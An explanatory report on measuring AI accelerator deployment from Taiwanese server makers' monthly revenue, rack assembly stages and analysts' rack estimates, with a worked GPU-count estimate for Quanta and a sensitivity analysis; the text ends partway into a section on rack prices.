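# Server makers' sales and rack shipments as measures of AI chip deployment

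## How an AI chip becomes part of a working rack

Most accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, reach their users inside finished servers and racks. A few manufacturers assemble these machines, chiefly Foxconn (formally Hon Hai Precision Industry), Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, all of Taiwan. They are original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build servers that another company sells under its own name or that a cloud company buys directly. Brand server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, called OEMs in the industry, sell under their own names and often buy parts or assembly from ODMs. Every company listed in Taiwan must publish its monthly revenue by the 10th of the following month, brand makers report each quarter, and analysts estimate how many AI racks leave the factories. These figures indirectly measure how many accelerators are going into data centers.

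Investors use such numbers to check sales forecasts, while researchers and governments use them to estimate how much computing power AI companies have and how much electricity it will need. Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, reports its revenue but almost never the number of chips it sells, probably because customers and competitors could then work out the average price of a chip.

### Packages, dies and the NVL72 rack

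A GPU, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells, starts as a die, one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. TSMC and Samsung make Nvidia's wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins dies and memory into a package, the finished chip that a factory mounts on a board. Each package holds two large compute dies in Blackwell, the generation Nvidia launched in its 2025 fiscal year, and in its successor, Rubin.

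*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes how the two dies in each package led to confusion over the rack's name. At Nvidia's developer conference in 2025, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, began to count every compute die as a GPU. The planned Rubin rack had 72 packages and therefore 144 dies, so Nvidia announced it as the VR NVL144 (VR for Vera Rubin, the names of its CPU and GPU). In late December 2025, just before the CES trade show, the company went back to counting packages and renamed the rack the VR NVL72, though it still had 72 packages. Multiplying a 2025 forecast of NVL144 racks by 144 therefore gives twice the true number of packages.

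The NVL72 is a cabinet that links 72 GPU packages into one system. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) describe the original version, the GB200. It has 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers that each hold two boards. Each board carries two GPU packages and one CPU, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine switch trays hold the chips that route data among the GPUs over 5,184 copper cables. The GB300 and VR200 keep this layout, but Chu and colleagues note that the VR200, the Rubin version, has 36 switch chips and draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 18 chips and 120 to 140 kilowatts for the GB200.

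For data centers that could not power and cool 72 GPUs in one cabinet, Nvidia also offered the GB200 NVL36x2, which spreads them over two adjoining cabinets. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to choose this version, so a "rack" in a forecast from that period may mean 36 GPUs or 72. Nvidia sells the Rubin rack only as a single cabinet.

The older design is the HGX server, which has eight GPUs on one baseboard and, in the H100 version, two x86 CPUs. Nine of these servers hold as many GPUs as one NVL72, but the fast links connect only GPUs in the same server. HGX machines still ship. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, a sales brochure, offers liquid-cooled versions with the B300 chip, and Nvidia also has an eight-GPU Rubin version. According to Chu and colleagues, most Blackwell GPUs go into the rack-scale design, but their public text gives no exact share. A count of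 NVL72 racks therefore misses a minority of Nvidia's GPUs, of uncertain size, and every custom chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

### From package to power-on

Manufacturers describe the stages of assembly with numbered levels. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* defines L6 as a barebones server, L10 as a complete server, L11 as an integrated rack and L12 as a cluster of several racks, but notes that the scope varies by manufacturer. AMAX, a server integrator, places GPU card installation at level 7 and CPU installation at level 9. An NVL72 does not follow AMAX's sequence, because its GPUs and CPUs are already on the board at L6. For these racks, L6 means a tested board, L10 a complete compute tray and L11 a complete, tested rack.

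**Board (L6).** Wistron and Foxconn are the main suppliers of Blackwell and Rubin boards, according to Chu and colleagues. At this stage they work as Nvidia's contractors. The *2026 Annual Report* lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package Nvidia's final products. Nvidia normally still owns the chip at this point and sells it as part of the finished board.

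Several kinds of company can buy that board. In its quarterly filing for the period to 26 April 2026, Nvidia counts ODMs, brands, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators among its "direct customers", and calls those who buy through them "indirect customers". Nvidia adds that some direct customers hire outside integrators to complete the build, so a cloud company can buy the GPUs itself and have an ODM put them into racks. This may be common. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $12.0 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue that quarter, about 15 percent, and American customers for 78 percent. Since Taiwanese companies build most of the racks, many of the GPUs in their factories probably belong to an American cloud company or brand. When the customer owns the chips, an arrangement known as consignment, the assembler's revenue excludes the chips' value.

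Most of what Nvidia sells to Taiwanese companies also ends up abroad. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from customers based in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

**Compute tray (L10).** In the Blackwell generation, many manufacturers bought boards from Nvidia, built trays around them and sold the trays to their own clients. Workers had to route fragile cables through a crowded chassis. Rubin trays have no internal cables. Their modules plug into a central circuit board, which Huang said at CES cut assembly from two hours to five minutes. Chu and colleagues found that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated tray assembly. Smaller ODMs and brands either order trays from one of the three or assemble them without automation.

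Nvidia may want more of this step for itself. In late 2025 TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed reports that Nvidia could start supplying partners with finished Rubin trays, which probably represent around 90 percent of a server's cost. Wistron responded that it continued to handle the work. Both can be true, since Wistron could build trays that Nvidia then sells. For reading the companies' accounts, who sells the tray matters more than who builds it. If Nvidia sells it, Nvidia's sale comes one step later in production, and an ODM that used to buy boards and resell trays may book only an assembly fee for handling the same number of GPUs.

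**Rack (L11).** ODMs and brands install the compute and switch trays in the cabinet, connect power, cooling and cabling, and test the complete rack. This may happen far from the factory that made the boards. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* shows the company making boards in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and assembling servers and racks nearer to customers, in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru.

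**Delivery, installation and power-on.** An ODM delivers the tested rack to a cloud company's data center, or a brand delivers it to its own customer. If the supplier owned the GPUs until then, it now books the full price of the rack, so chips already counted in Nvidia's revenue are counted again in the supplier's. Wiwynn and Supermicro both sell on-site services after delivery, and Supermicro also tests complete clusters. The building has to be ready for the rack, which in Nvidia's reference design for Rubin takes in alternating current at 415 to 480 volts, needs liquid cooling for every compute tray, and needs network connections between its GPUs and the other racks in the cluster. The operator then switches the rack on and tests it with neighboring racks before putting it to work. Nobody books a hardware sale at that point, and no regular public statistic records it.

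The table sets out the usual case for an Nvidia GPU. Contracts differ, above all over who owns the chip between L6 and delivery.

| Step | Who does the work | Who owns the chip | Who books a sale | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished package | TSMC and other suppliers | Nvidia | TSMC, for wafers and packaging | TSMC's monthly sales; Nvidia's quarterly inventories, in dollars |
| Board (L6) | Foxconn, Wistron | Nvidia, until it sells the board | The assembler, for its work; Nvidia, when it sells the board | Foxconn's and Wistron's monthly sales; Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue |
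| Compute tray (L10) | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron; some smaller ODMs and brands | The buyer of the board: an ODM, a brand or a cloud company | The tray maker, if it supplies another company | The ODM's monthly sales |
| Tested rack (L11) | ODMs such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn; brands such as Dell and Supermicro | The same buyer, or whoever bought the tray | Usually nobody until the rack ships | None for racks; unsold goods appear in the maker's quarterly inventories |
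| Delivery | The ODM or brand, with freight companies | The cloud company or other final customer | The ODM or brand, for the whole rack or for a fee and its own parts | ODMs' monthly sales; Dell's and Supermicro's quarterly results; analysts' estimates of racks |
| Installation | The data center operator, often with the supplier's technicians | The final customer | The supplier, for services | None for racks; cloud companies' quarterly capital spending, in dollars |
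| Power-on | The data center operator | The final customer | Nobody, for hardware | None |

### Produced, sold, shipped, in service

News reports often use "shipments" or "deployments" for any of four quantities: chips produced, chips sold, racks shipped and racks in service. If all four are counted in GPUs since production of a chip began, no total can exceed the one before it. The gaps can be large while output is growing.

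*Chips produced* are the packages that come off the packaging lines. Nvidia does not publish this number, but its inventories show that production and sales can diverge. Inventories rose from $21.4 billion in late January 2026 to $31.6 billion in late July, according to its filing for the second quarter of fiscal 2027 (Nvidia, 2026). The increase equals almost a quarter of the cost of everything the company sold in those six months. It overstates the growth in unsold GPUs because inventories also include raw materials, half-finished goods and other products. In April, finished goods made up only $9.2 billion of the $25.8 billion total.

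*Chips sold* are those for which Nvidia has booked revenue. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Neither figure converts directly into a number of GPUs, because data center revenue also includes networking equipment and Nvidia sells its products in different forms. *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report, describes them as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", so a sale may be a full rack or only part of one.

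Companies do occasionally disclose unit figures. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs by the middle of 2028. If they all go into NVL72 racks, that is about 27,800 racks counting each package as a GPU, or half as many counting each die as one, as Huang did in 2025. Either way, the figure is a plan, and the hardware should not be counted as shipped until it leaves a factory.

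*Racks shipped* are complete cabinets that have left an assembler. The figures come from analysts and occasionally from the manufacturers. They exclude boards and trays that Nvidia has sold but that have not yet been built into racks, unless the analyst converts trays into "rack-equivalents" of 72 GPUs each.

*Racks in service* do useful work, which is what most people mean by deployment. Companies seldom announce when racks reach this stage. Nvidia said in its results for the October quarter that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped", and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius as places where it is shipping. Those shipments don't show how many of the racks had power by then. Earlier in the year, Nvidia warned investors that shortages of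 data centers, energy or capital could delay its customers' deployments.

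## What Taiwan's monthly sales reports contain

The monthly sales of Taiwan's server makers are the earliest public figures on these steps. Foxconn usually publishes its total on the fifth of the following month. By 5 July 2026, investors knew that its second-quarter sales had risen 40 percent, as Wu (2026) reported in *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai’s sales beat on continued AI demand*. Its full accounts for that quarter were not due until mid-August.

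### The rule and the figure

Article 36 of the Securities and Exchange Act, which Taiwan's Presidential Office published in *證券交易法* (2012), requires a company to announce and file its "operating status" for the previous month by the 10th. The same article allows 45 days for the reports on the first three quarters, which an accountant must review, and three months for the annual report, which needs a full audit. The monthly report needs neither a review nor an audit, but the act sets prison terms of one to seven years for false entries in the business documents it requires, which probably include this one.

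For "operating status", an industrial company that uses international accounting standards has to report only its consolidated revenue each month, according to the Financial Supervisory Commission's table of filing duties, *公開發行公司應公告或向本會申報事項一覽表*. The table doesn't require a split by product, customer or country, or any figures for units, costs or profit. Companies upload the revenue figure to an official disclosure site, the Market Observation Post System (MOPS), and the government offers the figures for all listed companies as a free dataset, *Monthly Summary of Operating Income of Listed Companies* (2015).

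Consolidated revenue is the revenue of the whole group, including subsidiaries but excluding sales between group companies. Until the end of 2012, companies had to report only the parent company's revenue, according to TEJ's *上市(櫃)月營收盈餘* (2020), a guide to a commercial database. Fewer than half of the companies with consolidated accounts chose to report group revenue before then, so a series that runs through January 2013 combines parent-only revenue with group revenue. TEJ also overwrites a month's figure when the company restates it a year later, so downloads of the same series made at different times can differ.

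The lack of an audit matters much less than the difficulty of knowing what the revenue was for. Foxconn's three monthly reports for July to September 2026 add up to NT$3,026.9 billion. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) gives the quarter's revenue as NT$3,016 billion, which is 0.4 percent lower. Foxconn did not revise its monthly figures to match, since the year-to-date total it published in December still includes the original ones. A month later, it also lowered its October figure by about 0.01 percent.

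According to *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy* (Shen, 2015), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, monthly sales reporting is unique to Taiwan. Shen matched 18,782 reports from 2013 and 2014 with share prices and found that prices moved in the direction of the news, more sharply when it was bad. Investors evidently learn something from the reports. This doesn't show that the reports can measure AI chip deployment, because a share price can respond to total sales without anybody knowing how many AI servers those sales include.

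### Four companies, four mixtures

The table gives the latest figures for the four main manufacturers, in billions of New Taiwan dollars. Wistron's totals include those of its subsidiary Wiwynn, so adding the two rows would count Wiwynn's sales twice.

| Company | Latest month | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on the year, 2026 to date | Main products besides AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 1,260.8 (November) | 3,016 | 41.4% (11 months) | iPhones and other consumer electronics, computers, components, network equipment |
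| Quanta | 353.3 (October) | 1,115.5 | 99.9% (10 months) | Notebooks, ordinary servers |
| Wistron | 402.6 (October) | 1,149.1 | 99.5% (10 months) | Notebooks, desktops, ordinary servers |
| Wiwynn | 144.9 (monthly average, July to September) | 434.6 | 54.0% (10 months) | Ordinary servers and storage for cloud companies |

Quanta's gross margin was 5.02 percent in the second quarter and Wistron's was 5.66 percent, according to 黃 (2026), in *廣達10月營收年增翻倍！前10月突破3.3兆元 緯創緊追在後*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Quanta therefore spent about NT$95 of every NT$100 in revenue on the cost of the goods, mostly parts. As a result, an ODM's revenue follows the price of the parts it buys at least as closely as the amount of assembly it does.

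**Foxconn** is the largest of the four and the hardest to interpret, because it assembles iPhones as well as AI racks. Its revenue in November 2026 was 49.3 percent higher than a year earlier and 3.4 percent lower than in October, according to SETN's *雲端引擎停不下！鴻海11月營收1兆2,608億 AI拉貨增49%* (2026). With each monthly total, Foxconn voluntarily comments on its four product groups. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai posts record July revenue* lists these as cloud and networking products, which include AI servers; computing products; components and other products; and smart consumer electronics. Foxconn describes each group's growth in words such as "strong", "significant" or "flattish", without giving amounts.

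These comments are rough, but they can reverse what a reader would infer from the total. *Foxconn posts record August sales in Taiwan on AI server demand* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Foxconn's revenue fell by 2.6 percent from July to August 2026, while its cloud and networking revenue grew significantly. In October the total rose by 12.7 percent to a record. *Foxconn October revenue tops NT$1.3T on consumer and AI demand* (Tu, 2026) credits consumer products, computers and components, and *鸿海10月营收创单月新高，同比增长45.7%* (DoNews, 2026) reports a slight fall in cloud and networking. DoNews generates such briefs by machine, so this one is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Tu's list, which omits cloud products. In November the total fell again, while cloud and networking grew significantly on demand for AI products. The total and the group that contains the AI servers therefore probably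 moved in opposite directions in three months out of four.

Foxconn gives each product group's percentage of revenue only with its quarterly results. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and networking made up 54 percent of revenue, or about NT$1.63 trillion, and smart consumer electronics made up 29 percent. Taiwan News noted that cloud and networking had overtaken consumer electronics only in the second quarter of 2025. The cloud and networking figure is too broad to measure AI server sales, since it includes ordinary servers and network equipment. Steven Tseng, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told AFP that AI servers accounted for most of the cloud business's growth, but that doesn't establish their share of its total revenue.

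Wistron had the fastest growth in October. Its revenue rose 5.7 percent from the previous month and 117.6 percent from a year earlier, to NT$402.6 billion (Lee, 2026, *Wistron October revenue more than doubles as AI server demand surges*). Wistron also makes personal computers, but these can hardly explain a doubling. *Taiwan server makers post strong May sales* (Lee, 2026) describes a weak notebook market while the server makers' sales were climbing.

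**Wiwynn** has the simplest product mix. It sells almost nothing but servers, racks and related equipment to large cloud companies, so phone and notebook sales don't distort its figures. Its third-quarter revenue was 62.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but this comparison is less reliable because Wiwynn changed its accounting in April 2026, between the two quarters.

### Quanta's October report

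Alongside its revenue, Quanta reports one other figure, the number of notebooks it shipped. In October 2026, notebook shipments fell about 36 percent, from 4.2 million to 2.7 million. Revenue nevertheless rose 8.6 percent, from NT$325.3 billion to NT$353.3 billion, and was 104 percent higher than in October 2025. 黃 took this as a sign that AI servers and other expensive products were making up more of Quanta's revenue.

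The arithmetic supports part of that reading. If an average notebook brought in the same price *P* in both months, revenue from everything else changed by

NT$27.9 billion + (1.5 million × *P*).

The first term is the rise in total revenue, and the second adds back the fall in notebook revenue. Quanta's report doesn't give a notebook price, so *P* is a guess. If *P* is NT$20,000, or about $600, notebook revenue fell from NT$84 billion to NT$54 billion and all other revenue rose from about NT$241 billion to NT$299 billion, a gain of 24 percent. The gain is 19 percent if *P* is NT$15,000 and 30 percent if it is NT$25,000.

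Notebook revenue almost certainly fell, because the average price would have had to rise by 56 percent in one month to keep it steady. If so, Quanta's other sales grew by more than NT$27.9 billion, and servers are the only other business large enough to account for most of that growth.

It is much harder to say what kind of servers they were. The increase could have come from Nvidia racks, racks with custom chips, ordinary servers or a mix. Some of it could reflect higher prices for the same machines. Even if all of it came from AI racks, estimating the number of GPUs would require knowing the price of a rack and whether Quanta or its customer had bought the chips. The report also doesn't show when Quanta built the machines, since a rack finished in September but shipped in October counts as October revenue.

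Quanta's October rise should be read with caution because it followed a much larger fall in September, when revenue dropped by 23.3 percent, or almost NT$99 billion. October made up only 28 percent of that loss, leaving revenue 17 percent below August's record. SETN's *9月營收月減23% 法人卻喊「這大廠」目標價400元！關鍵原因曝光* (2026) attributes the September fall to slower ordering by cloud companies and the timing of projects. At NT$20,000 each, Quanta would have had to ship nearly 5 million fewer notebooks than in August to lose that much revenue, and it still shipped 4.2 million in September. Server revenue must therefore have fallen steeply in September and partly recovered in October.

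Neither month is good evidence of a change in demand. Cloud companies order racks in large batches, and a batch that ships a few days late moves its whole value into the next month's sales. That September, Quanta's revenue fell by almost a quarter while Foxconn's rose by about a quarter.

### Cleaning the series

Adding up three months of sales removes much of this noise. Quanta's sales from July to October were about NT$366 billion, NT$424 billion, NT$325 billion and NT$353 billion, with the July and August figures worked back from its quarterly total and the September decline. Monthly sales fell 23 percent in September and rose 8.6 percent in October, but the three-month sum fell only about 1 percent, from NT$1,115.5 billion for July to September to about NT$1,102.6 billion for August to October. The smaller change better describes a company whose sales had levelled off at a very high rate.

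Comparing a month's sales with those of the same month a year earlier accounts for seasonal swings. Foxconn's figures for the autumns of 2025 and 2026, in billions of New Taiwan dollars, show why this is necessary.

| Month | 2025 | Change on month | 2026 | Change on month | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 606.5 | −1.2% | 921.8 | −2.6% | +52.0% |
| September | 837.1 | +38.0% | 1,158.6 | +25.7% | +38.4% |
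| October | 895.7 | +7.0% | 1,305.3 | +12.7% | +45.7% |
| November | 844.3 | −5.7% | 1,260.8 | −3.4% | +49.3% |

The 2025 figures come from RTTNews' *Hon Hai August revenues up 10.61%* (2025), Focus Taiwan, the company's October filing (Hon Hai, 2025), and Shu's *Foxconn reports record November sales, sees clearer 4Q25 demand* (2025). In each month, revenue moved in the same direction in both years. The 3.4 percent fall in November 2026 does not by itself indicate a slowdown, because revenue fell by more in November 2025, during a boom.

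iPhone seasons explain some of this. Customers stock up before Apple's autumn launches, and Foxconn's chairman said in November 2025 that consumer electronics was entering its peak shipping season, according to the trade site I-Connect007. The pattern is older than the AI boom. In October 2023, before any NVL72 rack existed, Foxconn's sales rose more than 12 percent from the previous month, almost the same increase as in October 2026, because of what the company called "significant" growth in consumer electronics, Focus Taiwan reported. Record autumn sales at Foxconn are therefore not evidence about AI if the company doesn't comment on cloud and networking.

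**Quarter-end shipments** are less regular. Manufacturers and their customers have reasons to finish deliveries before they close their quarterly books, and Foxconn's 38 percent revenue jump in September 2025 is consistent with this. Focus Taiwan attributed much of the jump to AI racks, while consumer electronics stayed flat. But Quanta's revenue fell sharply that same month, and Foxconn's fell by 4.4 percent in June 2026, also the last month of a quarter (Taiwan Stock Exchange, 2026). A fixed correction for the last month of the quarter would therefore add more error than it removed. Adding up revenue over the whole quarter avoids the need for one.

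Unlike other seasonal effects, the Lunar New Year can distort year-over-year comparisons because its date moves. The holiday began in late January in 2025 and in mid-February in 2026. Foxconn's revenue for February 2026 was only 8.1 percent higher than a year earlier, but its revenue for January and February together was 21.6 percent higher, according to the company's February filing, Hon Hai (2026). Its January growth works out at about 36 percent. Analysts usually add the two months together for this reason.

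Annual growth rates are also slow to show turning points. Quanta's revenue for the first ten months of 2026 was almost double that of a year earlier, yet its third-quarter revenue was only 7.6 percent higher than in the second quarter. If its sales had stopped growing in the spring, annual growth would still have stayed high for months. Comparing three-month totals with both the previous three months and the same months a year earlier shows recent growth as well as annual growth.

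**Currency** distorts the series because the companies report in New Taiwan dollars but bill most of their large customers in US dollars. When the Taiwanese currency weakens, the same shipment produces more reported revenue. By SETN's figures, Foxconn's growth in November 2026 was 49.3 percent in New Taiwan dollars but about 41.9 percent in US dollars, and its monthly decline was 3.4 percent in New Taiwan dollars but 5.2 percent in US dollars. The effect ran the other way in October 2025, when Foxconn's revenue rose by 11.3 percent in local currency and 15.4 percent in US dollars, according to a report on the investment site Longport (2025).

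Dividing each month's revenue by that month's average exchange rate gives a better US dollar figure than those in news stories. News agencies probably use the rate on the day they publish, which can differ noticeably from the average for the month of the sales. Focus Taiwan gave Foxconn's July 2026 revenue as $29.27 billion, which implies a rate of NT$32.3 to the US dollar. Focus Taiwan's *AI boom sees Hon Hai report record August sales* (2026) gave August revenue as $29.14 billion, which implies a rate of NT$31.6. Revenue fell by 0.4 percent in those US dollar figures, but by 2.6 percent in New Taiwan dollars.

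After these steps, Foxconn's growth looks lower than the 49 percent reported for November. Its revenue for September to November was about 45 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, and several points of that came from the exchange rate. The remaining growth still combines phones, computers and servers, and separating them requires the product shares in the quarterly results. Some of it also reflects higher prices. IT之家's *鸿海精密 11 月销售额达 1.26 万亿新台币创新高，同比增长 49%* (2026) relays the company's comment that rising shipment prices contributed to its annual growth in both consumer electronics and computers.

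The rule covers every listed company, so the sales of companies that make rack parts offer a partial check. *Taiwan AI server tracker* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the suppliers of server chassis and of rail kits, the metal slides that hold servers in a rack, grew faster than other Taiwanese companies in the AI server business. Their revenue doesn't include the price of GPUs, so a new chip generation or a change in who buys the chips can't inflate it directly. But they also supply ordinary servers, and rack designs change, so their sales can check only the direction of change.

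### Errors in Chinese number units

Correct sales figures can be mistranslated because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, not thousands as in English. The relevant units are 億 (100 million) and 兆 (a trillion in Taiwan). Chinese has no single character for a billion, so translators have to divide a figure in 億 by ten to get billions. If they forget, the result is ten times too high.

Lee (2026), in *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment*, seems to overstate Wiwynn's third-quarter revenue tenfold by translating the Chinese unit 億 (100 million) as "billion". The article gives NT$4,346.18 billion, or $132.2 billion, while 黃 gives 4,346.18億, which is NT$434.618 billion. The dollar figure should therefore be about $13.2 billion.

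Other companies' accounts show that the NT$4,346 billion figure for Wiwynn is wrong. It is almost four times the quarterly revenue of Wiwynn's parent, Wistron, which was NT$1,149 billion including Wiwynn's sales. It also exceeds Foxconn's revenue of NT$3,016 billion.

IT之家 made a different error in reporting Foxconn's November revenue. It converted 1兆2,608億 (1.2608 trillion) New Taiwan dollars into 52.76 billion yuan, but the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article gives about 255 billion. The conversion must have dropped the leading trillion, because 52.76 billion yuan is the value of 2,608億 (260.8 billion) New Taiwan dollars. The article puts revenue for November 2025 at 170.8 billion yuan, so the incorrect figure implies that sales fell by more than two-thirds over the year, although they rose by 49 percent.

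Growth rates can also be misread. Lee wrote that Wistron's October revenue was up "1.18 times year-over-year". Revenue had risen 117.6 percent, to 2.18 times its level a year earlier. A reader who took the phrase to mean 1.18 times the earlier level would record growth of 18 percent.

The original filings don't use the Chinese units, but their scale is easy to overlook. Foxconn's February filing lists revenue of 595,813,348 under a heading that gives the unit as NT$1,000, so the revenue was NT$595.8 billion. The summary on ticker.app, a website that carries the filing, gives it as NT$595,813,348 (about $18 million), which is a thousand times too small.

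## Converting server revenue into a number of accelerators

Analysts convert a server maker's revenue into a number of accelerators with simple arithmetic, but most of the inputs are estimates. The formula is

accelerators = revenue × AI server share × chip-family share ÷ price per rack × accelerators per rack.

The AI server share is the fraction of the company's revenue that comes from AI servers. The chip-family share is the fraction of that AI revenue that comes from racks with one kind of chip, such as Nvidia's GB300. The method works only if the company's revenue includes the price of the chips, which it doesn't under consignment.

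### A worked example

Quanta suits the method best of the four main manufacturers because AI servers make up the largest share of its revenue. Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (May 2026) estimates that AI servers will bring in 68 percent of Quanta's revenue in 2026, compared with 44 percent at Wiwynn, 35 percent at Wistron and 32 percent at Foxconn. The report also estimates that a cloud company pays an ODM $3,994,551 for a GB300 rack.

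For the third quarter of 2026, the calculation runs as follows:

- Revenue in dollars: NT$1,115.5 billion ÷ 33 = $33.80 billion
- AI server revenue: $33.80 billion × 0.68 = $22.99 billion
- Racks: $22.99 billion ÷ $3.9946 million = about 5,755
- GPUs: 5,755 × 72 = about 414,000

The third step sets the chip-family share to 1, which assumes that all the AI servers Quanta sold were GB300 racks. Quanta also sold other AI servers, so the resulting count of GB300 GPUs is more likely to be too high than too low.

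### Where the inputs come from

Revenue is the most reliable input. *毛利率不如預期！廣達今挫逾3% 法人點2關鍵喊買、降目標價*, a report by the Taiwanese television network TVBS on Quanta's November results call, gives third-quarter revenue of NT$1.15 trillion, 3 percent more than the total of the monthly reports. The article also gives growth of 8 percent over the second quarter, when revenue was NT$1,036.6 billion, according to 黃. That growth rate fits the monthly total, so the NT$1.15 trillion figure is probably a mistake.

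The exchange rate adds a little uncertainty. *Wistron ITS reports record third-quarter profit as AI and semiconductor focus accelerates* (Lee, 2026) used a rate of about NT$32.9 to the dollar in early November. News reports on Foxconn's summer sales imply rates as low as 31.6, so the average for the quarter was probably nearer 32 than 33. Using 32 would raise the GPU count by 3 percent.

**The AI server share** of revenue comes from occasional company remarks and analysts' models. Quanta told investors in November 2025 that servers made up about 70 percent of its third-quarter revenue and AI servers 70 percent of server revenue, according to the Taiwanese broker KGI's *3Q25 EPS 超前；2026 年 AI 伺服器營收年增三位數* (2025). AI servers therefore made up about 49 percent of total revenue, close to Morgan Stanley's figure of 50 percent for all of 2025.

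The 68 percent is a forecast for all of 2026, made in May, and may not fit the third quarter. *AI server boom, hyperscaler demand to drive sharp revenue inflection for Quanta* (Sharma, 2026) gives an independent comparison. In June, the average analyst forecast collected by the data service Visible Alpha was NT$2.5 trillion of AI server revenue in 2026, about 81 percent of the NT$3.1 trillion forecast for all servers. At that ratio, AI servers would reach 68 percent of Quanta's total revenue if all servers made up about 84 percent. That is plausible, since servers made up 70 percent in 2025 and a Taiwanese broker cited by TVBS expects 85 to 90 percent in 2027.

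Quanta's gross margin is a weaker check on the AI server share of its revenue. AI racks lower the margin because Quanta resells expensive chips with little markup. Morgan Stanley's figures imply a margin of about 2.7 percent on a GB300 rack. Quanta's overall margin was 6.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when AI servers made up 49 percent of revenue, so the margin on everything else must have been nearly 11 percent. If neither margin had changed, the 4.8 percent overall margin that Quanta reported a year later would imply an AI server share of about 74 percent. But Quanta also blamed rising notebook costs for the decline, so the true share was probably smaller. Together, these checks suggest a share between 60 and 75 percent.

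The choice of AI share matters more at Foxconn. EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales* (2026) reported that the company's broad cloud and networking group brought in 54 percent of third-quarter revenue. The formula gives about 890,000 GPUs for the quarter if that figure is used as the AI share, and 527,000 if Morgan Stanley's annual estimate of 32 percent is used instead. The annual estimate may be too low for a quarter in which AI sales were growing fast, but using the product group's share is certain to produce an overcount.

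**The chip-family share** is the least certain input. None of the four manufacturers regularly publishes how its AI revenue divides among Nvidia racks, eight-GPU servers and custom chips, so analysts infer it from what they know about each company's customers.

**The price per rack** is also an estimate. Morgan Stanley estimates what an ODM would charge a large cloud company by adding up the prices of the parts, some of which it learns from suppliers. A rack from a brand such as Dell costs more because the brand adds a profit, so dividing a brand's revenue by the ODM price would overstate the number of racks it sold. Real prices also vary with order size, the amount of storage and the contract date.

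**The number of accelerators per rack** is exact once the type of rack is known, as long as everyone counts packages and not dies.

### Which inputs matter most

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, a 10 percent error in revenue or in either share causes a 10 percent error in the result. Some inputs are likely to be less accurate than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from a result of 414,000 GPUs.

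| Input | Worked example | Alternative | GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate (NT$ per US$) | 33 | 31.6 | 433,000 | +4% |
| AI server share | 68% | 75% | 457,000 | +10% |
| AI server share | 68% | 60% | 366,000 | −12% |
| Price of a GB300 rack | $3.99 million | $4.37 million | 379,000 | −9% |
| Rubin's share of AI revenue | 0% | 19% | 376,000 | −9% |
| NVL72 racks' share of AI revenue | 100% | 70% | 290,000 | −30% |
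| Price of a VR200 rack used for all racks | $3.99 million | $7.80 million | 212,000 | −49% |

The $4.37 million is Morgan Stanley's GB300 price with the memory cost doubled. Some increase is likely, since SETN's *AI機櫃價格漲價！6檔ODM受惠出列* (2026) reported at the end of August that memory and other parts were making AI racks more expensive. The 19 percent is Rubin's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending 25 October. It probably overstates Rubin's share of Quanta's sales from July to September, because Quanta doesn't expect larger Rubin shipments until the first quarter of 2027. The 70 percent is an assumption, used to show the effect of a sizable business in other AI servers.

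For the third quarter of 2026, the estimate depends most on the chip-family share and least on the exchange rate. Errors in several inputs can also add up. An AI server share of 60 percent, an NVL72 share of 70 percent and a rack price of $4.37 million together give about 234,000 GPUs. An AI server share of 75 percent and an exchange rate of 31.6, with every rack a GB300 at the original price, give 477,000. The estimate of Quanta's GPUs therefore varies by a factor of two, even though its revenue is known almost exactly.

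Estimates of growth in the number of accelerators are more reliable than estimates of the number itself if the errors stay the same. If an analyst's AI share is always a tenth too high, the count is a tenth too high every quarter, but its growth rate is right. The error changes when a new generation arrives at a different price, as the last row of the table suggests. Rubin racks are likely to be a small part of Quanta's third-quarter revenue but a large part of its revenue in 2027, when using the wrong price could produce an error of almost half.

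### Why a Rubin rack costs twice as much

Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack sells for $3.99 million and a VR200 rack for $7.80 million. Each rack has 72 GPUs, so the price per GPU is about $55,500 for the GB300 and $108,400 for the VR200. The table groups the bank's estimates, in thousands of dollars.

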